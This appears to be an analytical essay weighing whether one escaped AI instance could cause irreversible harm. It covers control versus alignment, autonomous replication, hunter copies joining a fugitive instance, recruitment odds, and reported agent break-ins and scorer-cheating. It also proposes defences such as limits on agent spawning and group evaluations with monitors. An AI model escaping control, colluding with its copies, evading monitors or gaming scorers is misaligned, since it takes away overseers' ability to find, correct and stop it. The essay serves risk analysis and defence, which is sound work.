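A person could also supply the motive. In 2023 an anonymous user gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it achieved nothing. A far more capable agent with the same orders would not need to develop the goal itself. But a human would have known its purpose from the start, so it is debatable whether the agent began without allies.

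### Control that works when companies use it

In an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the premise about getting free. They distinguish alignment, which makes an AI system itself less likely to take harmful actions, from control, which uses measures outside the system. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI capabilities if companies and governments invest in it.

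Their optimism depends on what companies do, which they admit they have misjudged before. They also say they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly hacking ability could improve. For an instance to get free, only one company has to leave out one important measure once. Many people who run open-weight models will have no control measures.

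Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument about timing. They expect dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and point out that the agents of 2026 became notorious while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If later models improve in small steps, companies should get more warnings before an instance can do lasting damage. Christiano doubts that the steps will stay small. He says in the podcast Mowshowitz summarises that automated AI research could produce ten years of progress in one. At that speed, a warning might come only a few weeks before the danger, which would be of little use to a company that takes months to change how it works.

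### Replication as a danger or a low bar

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, made the best-known case that an instance able to copy itself and adapt would be a point of no return. Once an AI can reliably cover the cost of its processors, he argues, it can keep multiplying until something limits it. People might then have to live with it like an endemic virus, because it could spread again if it survived in just one place. He put a 60% chance on a gradual and irreversible loss of control if such AIs could also hide and resist shutdown, though he did not expect the first ones to kill everybody.

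In the most prominent reply, a critic called this threat unconvincing. AIs living this way would have to survive at the fringes of society while people constantly tried to find them. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far fewer processors, and they would have to fool the police if they spent serious money. The critic was much more worried about the millions of other models that companies would be giving sensitive work, some of which might also be misaligned.

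The critic said that researchers introduced replication mainly as an easily measured benchmark that roughly tracks more serious dangers, and that people then mistook it for the danger itself. The critic added that "Paul" regretted this, presumably meaning Paul Christiano, whose research centre ran the first replication tests.

Another participant defended replication as a limit on risk, since a model that can't even keep itself running probably can't do much direct harm either. The critic accepted this, but only because replication is such a low bar. A decent software engineer could probably do what it requires, while the more plausible catastrophes require expert or superhuman hacking. By the end the two largely agreed that failing a replication test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous as a fugitive, but that a model that passes may still be far from able to do serious harm. The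 participants also noted an important exception, which is that a model with generous access inside its own company could cause serious trouble there even if it couldn't keep itself running for a week outside.

The critic's point about keeping up has become more important as progress has accelerated. An escaped instance normally keeps the weights it left with. The AI Security Institute found that, up to mid-2025, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete doubled every eight months. At that pace, an instance that hid for two years would face defenders whose models could handle tasks eight times as long as it could. It could load its memory onto a newer open-weight model, but open-weight models also trail the best closed ones.

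Segerie expects selection to help the escaped copies, because those best at hiding will survive. But selection needs variation, and copies of the same model have identical weights until they are retrained. At first they would differ only in their memories and instructions. That may allow some adaptation, but much less than the comparison with a virus suggests.

The gap would close if companies slowed down and escaped AIs did not. One participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that powerful escaped AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critic answered that a world able to halt AI companies could also restrict escaped agents. A slowdown was hypothetical then, but on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve later ones, Business Standard reports. An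 escaped AI would gain little from a six-week delay but could gain much more from a pause of several years.

Another objection to Segerie's picture was commercial. An AI will be able to cover its costs with help before it can do so without help, so somebody will run it for profit. If this is right, the first self-supporting AIs will have owners who set up their servers and open their accounts. Having owners makes survival much easier, and it also means the AI is not alone.

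### Harm before anyone responds

In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debated how people would respond to a dangerous AI with Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur. Korman argued that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people then get a chance to prevent further harm. For example, another company might warn the developer, and if the developer could no longer stop its system, the president could order a strike on the data centre. Shapira objected that he could not see who had the power to stop the AI.

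Korman's argument is fairly persuasive about extinction but doesn't address smaller disasters. People often need to see some damage before they respond. An attack that killed 5,000 people before somebody stopped it would be consistent with his account, and it would still be irreversible harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a narrower objection. They reject the assumption that any rogue agent will eventually find some way to do catastrophic harm, and would rather identify particular risks and defend against each. They single out hacking as urgent because agents can do it from start to finish on their own. This seems a sensible way to set priorities, but someone has to think of a route an agent might take before anyone can block it, and the agents at OpenAI found some routes that their operators had not thought of.

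Other AI systems could be decisive in stopping an uncontrolled instance, because defenders will have far more copies of the best models than it will. But those copies will help only if they follow the defenders' instructions.

### Warnings that are about many AIs

Christiano and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most prominent warnings of late 2026, and neither was mainly about one instance. Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. In his scenario, anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person facing the American military. He thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high, and compares it to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

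He stresses that such figures don't come from a model. His estimates have also risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By the November podcast, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He explained that AI had done much better than he had expected at research in mathematics and computer science, and that new evidence from METR and Anthropic suggested progress had roughly doubled in speed.

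BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes the world Paul Christiano discussed in his second lecture, where in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. This is a reason to worry about the direction of AI, but it is little evidence of what one of those systems could do. A month earlier, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said the summer's incidents had caused "very small-scale harms". He thought similar behaviour by very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might cause irreversible harm.

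Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents no worse behaved than those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would count as irreversible harm if people could not feasibly repair the damage or remove the botnet. He describes the Hugging Face agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, so his scenario relies on cooperation among agents as well as skill.

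Older arguments also depend on there being many AI systems. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argued that such a population could defeat humanity even if no copy were smarter than a person. His argument has almost no bearing on a single copy. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment likewise concerns whether AI systems' pursuit of power will be great enough "in aggregate" to disempower humanity. Segerie's case starts from one instance, but the danger comes from the population it creates.

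The official assessments are less alarming, partly because they are older or more cautious about evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that abilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests. These include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They roughly match the middle of the five-premise argument. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report's overall judgement is that current systems show early signs of some of these abilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous".

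The report appeared five months before the Hugging Face break-in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated August, also calls current abilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it does not provide independent support. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing studies on how well they measure what they claim to measure. It found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, and warned that this reflects immature evaluation methods rather than low risk.

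### A fugitive hunted by its copies

One instance might escape with its weights and run on a rented server. The developer could then start a thousand obedient copies of the same model and tell them to find the escaped instance.

The AI instances searching for the uncontrolled one are no more skilled than it is, but together they can do a thousand times as much work. They can also work openly, while it has to hide, and cloud companies will show them records and close accounts at their request. They can guess where it went by asking themselves where they would go in its place.

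If each hunter had an independent 1% chance of finding the fugitive on a given day, a thousand hunters would almost certainly find it on the first day. But the hunters share the fugitive's weights and may share its blind spots. If they would all overlook the same hiding place, a thousand hunters would do no better than one, which would have a 26% chance of finding the fugitive within 30 days. The fugitive can also guess where they will look. Adding human investigators, or models from another company, would reduce this problem.

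A lone instance would probably lose to defenders with the same abilities, more labour and legal access, unless it found a gap that they all missed. This suggests that one instance is not enough, but only if the defenders are obedient.

### The copies change sides

Suppose the thousand instances searching for an escaped one find it and join it. Its prospects go from poor to good even though its own abilities haven't changed, because it now has collaborators with access to the developer's records, and the people in charge believe the search is still going on.

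There are some reasons to expect copies of an AI to cooperate. They have the same dispositions, so an argument that persuades one may persuade many. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that players who know they reason alike should cooperate even when each could gain by cheating, because each can expect the others to make the same choice. An AI that accepted this argument might cooperate with its copies without communicating with them.

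The copies assigned to catch an escaped instance, however, have different instructions and have seen different things. Whether they would help it depends largely on its goal. If it wants to pass its own test, they have no reason to help, since they have tests of their own. If it wants to bring about some state of the world, every copy that shares that goal gains when any of them succeeds. At Hugging Face, agents risked their own tasks to get information for others, which suggests that copies can cooperate without being asked. But those agents faced the same obstacle and stood to learn from each other, and none had been told to catch the others.

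Recruiting is also risky for the uncontrolled instance, because a copy that refuses may report it. Suppose it approaches twenty copies, and each has a 95% chance of joining and a 5% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that all twenty join is only about 36% if they decide independently, but 95% if they always make the same decision. Small differences between copies therefore protect the developer, even when nearly every copy is willing to join.

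The same thousand copies could also end up helping in other ways, and the rule for acting alone then gives different answers.

| How the copies come to help | Does the instance act alone? |
|---|---|
| It started them itself | Yes |
| The developer started them, and it tricks them into helping | Yes |
| The developer started them, and they knowingly join it | No |
| They never communicate, but all do the same harmful thing | Unclear, as no instance leads |

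The damage could be the same in all four cases, so the rule is of little use to the victims or to a developer deciding how worried to be.

### A criminal who can only type

A lone human expert with the same skills is a useful comparison. For the comparison to be fair, the expert must be able to act only through a computer and know nobody who would help.

Skilled people have had this opportunity for decades, and no lone hacker is known to have done irreversible harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. In Kapoor and Narayanan's view, the usual obstacle for cybercriminals is making money from an attack, not breaking in, and most of them use fairly simple methods. An escaped instance would face this obstacle too, because it would need money to rent a server. A server for a large model costs much more than the few dollars a day a human can eat on, and anyone who finds the server can switch it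 off. The instance would also lack a human's legal identity.

The instance has some advantages over a human criminal even if it never copies itself. It can work all 8,760 hours in a year, more than four times the usual working year. It may be expert in dozens of fields, which almost no criminal is, and it has no prison sentence to fear. The historical record may also be reassuring because few people with exceptional skills want to kill thousands of strangers, rather than because one person couldn't do it. Still, these advantages would make the instance an unusually productive criminal, and don't obviously let it do alone what would otherwise take an army.

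An AI could do that by copying itself, which a human cannot do. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to roughly 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan use the Morris worm as an analogy for what AI hacking may soon do. People say that Morris acted alone and don't count the copies of his program as accomplices. Unlike those copies, copies of an AI agent might make plans, recruit other programs and refuse to continue, so treating them as one actor becomes less accurate as they diverge.

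### When one doesn't stay one

A single instance could start an incident, but it would probably need help to do irreversible harm. It would almost certainly need copies of itself to keep a power grid down for months or outlast a serious search. It would need human help to make a weapon, and it might need the defenders' AI systems to cooperate if it wanted the defenders' access. Whether one instance is enough therefore depends on whether it can reliably gain these copies and helpers before anybody stops it.

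A defender of the original question could reply that it always included harm done by other instances that the first one sets off. A single infected traveller can start an epidemic, even if later patients cause most of the infections. This is a fair reply and a good reason to take the first instance seriously, but it also means that an instance's danger depends heavily on its surroundings. The same weights could be harmless on an isolated machine and very dangerous in a company that runs a million copies with shared passwords.

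Developers can make it harder for one instance to become many without predicting which instance will go wrong. They can limit how many agents another agent may start, keep agents on unrelated jobs from exchanging messages, and avoid credentials that work across the whole fleet. But companies want agents that can delegate and work together, and limits strict enough to stop an uncontrolled instance might also prevent a good deal of useful work.

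Evaluators should also test groups of agents, in addition to single agents. They could place an agent designed to misbehave among copies with ordinary jobs, some of which include monitoring, and count how many report it, ignore it or help it. Repeating the test with monitors from another company would show how much the shared weights matter. These tests would measure the copies' willingness to change sides, which the thought experiment depends on, and would be much cheaper than a realistic test of replication.

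Capability thresholds have a similar gap. The International AI Safety Report warns that abilities may interact in ways nobody understands well, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Instances probably interact this way too, so a model might stay below a threshold when it works alone and go well past it in a group of a hundred, as the agents at OpenAI did with their projects for cheating the scorer. A company that sets a threshold should therefore specify how many instances the test allows, whether they can communicate, and what access they start with.

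Limits on copying and communication would not stop an instance that can do the harm alone. A forged warning of a missile attack or a single tampered software update could do great damage because the missiles, or the millions of machines waiting for the update, are already in place. Protection against these has to be built around the target, much as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend for specific risks. For example, a software company can send each update to a few thousand machines first, so that a fault or malicious change that shows up quickly does far less damage, however many instances were involved.
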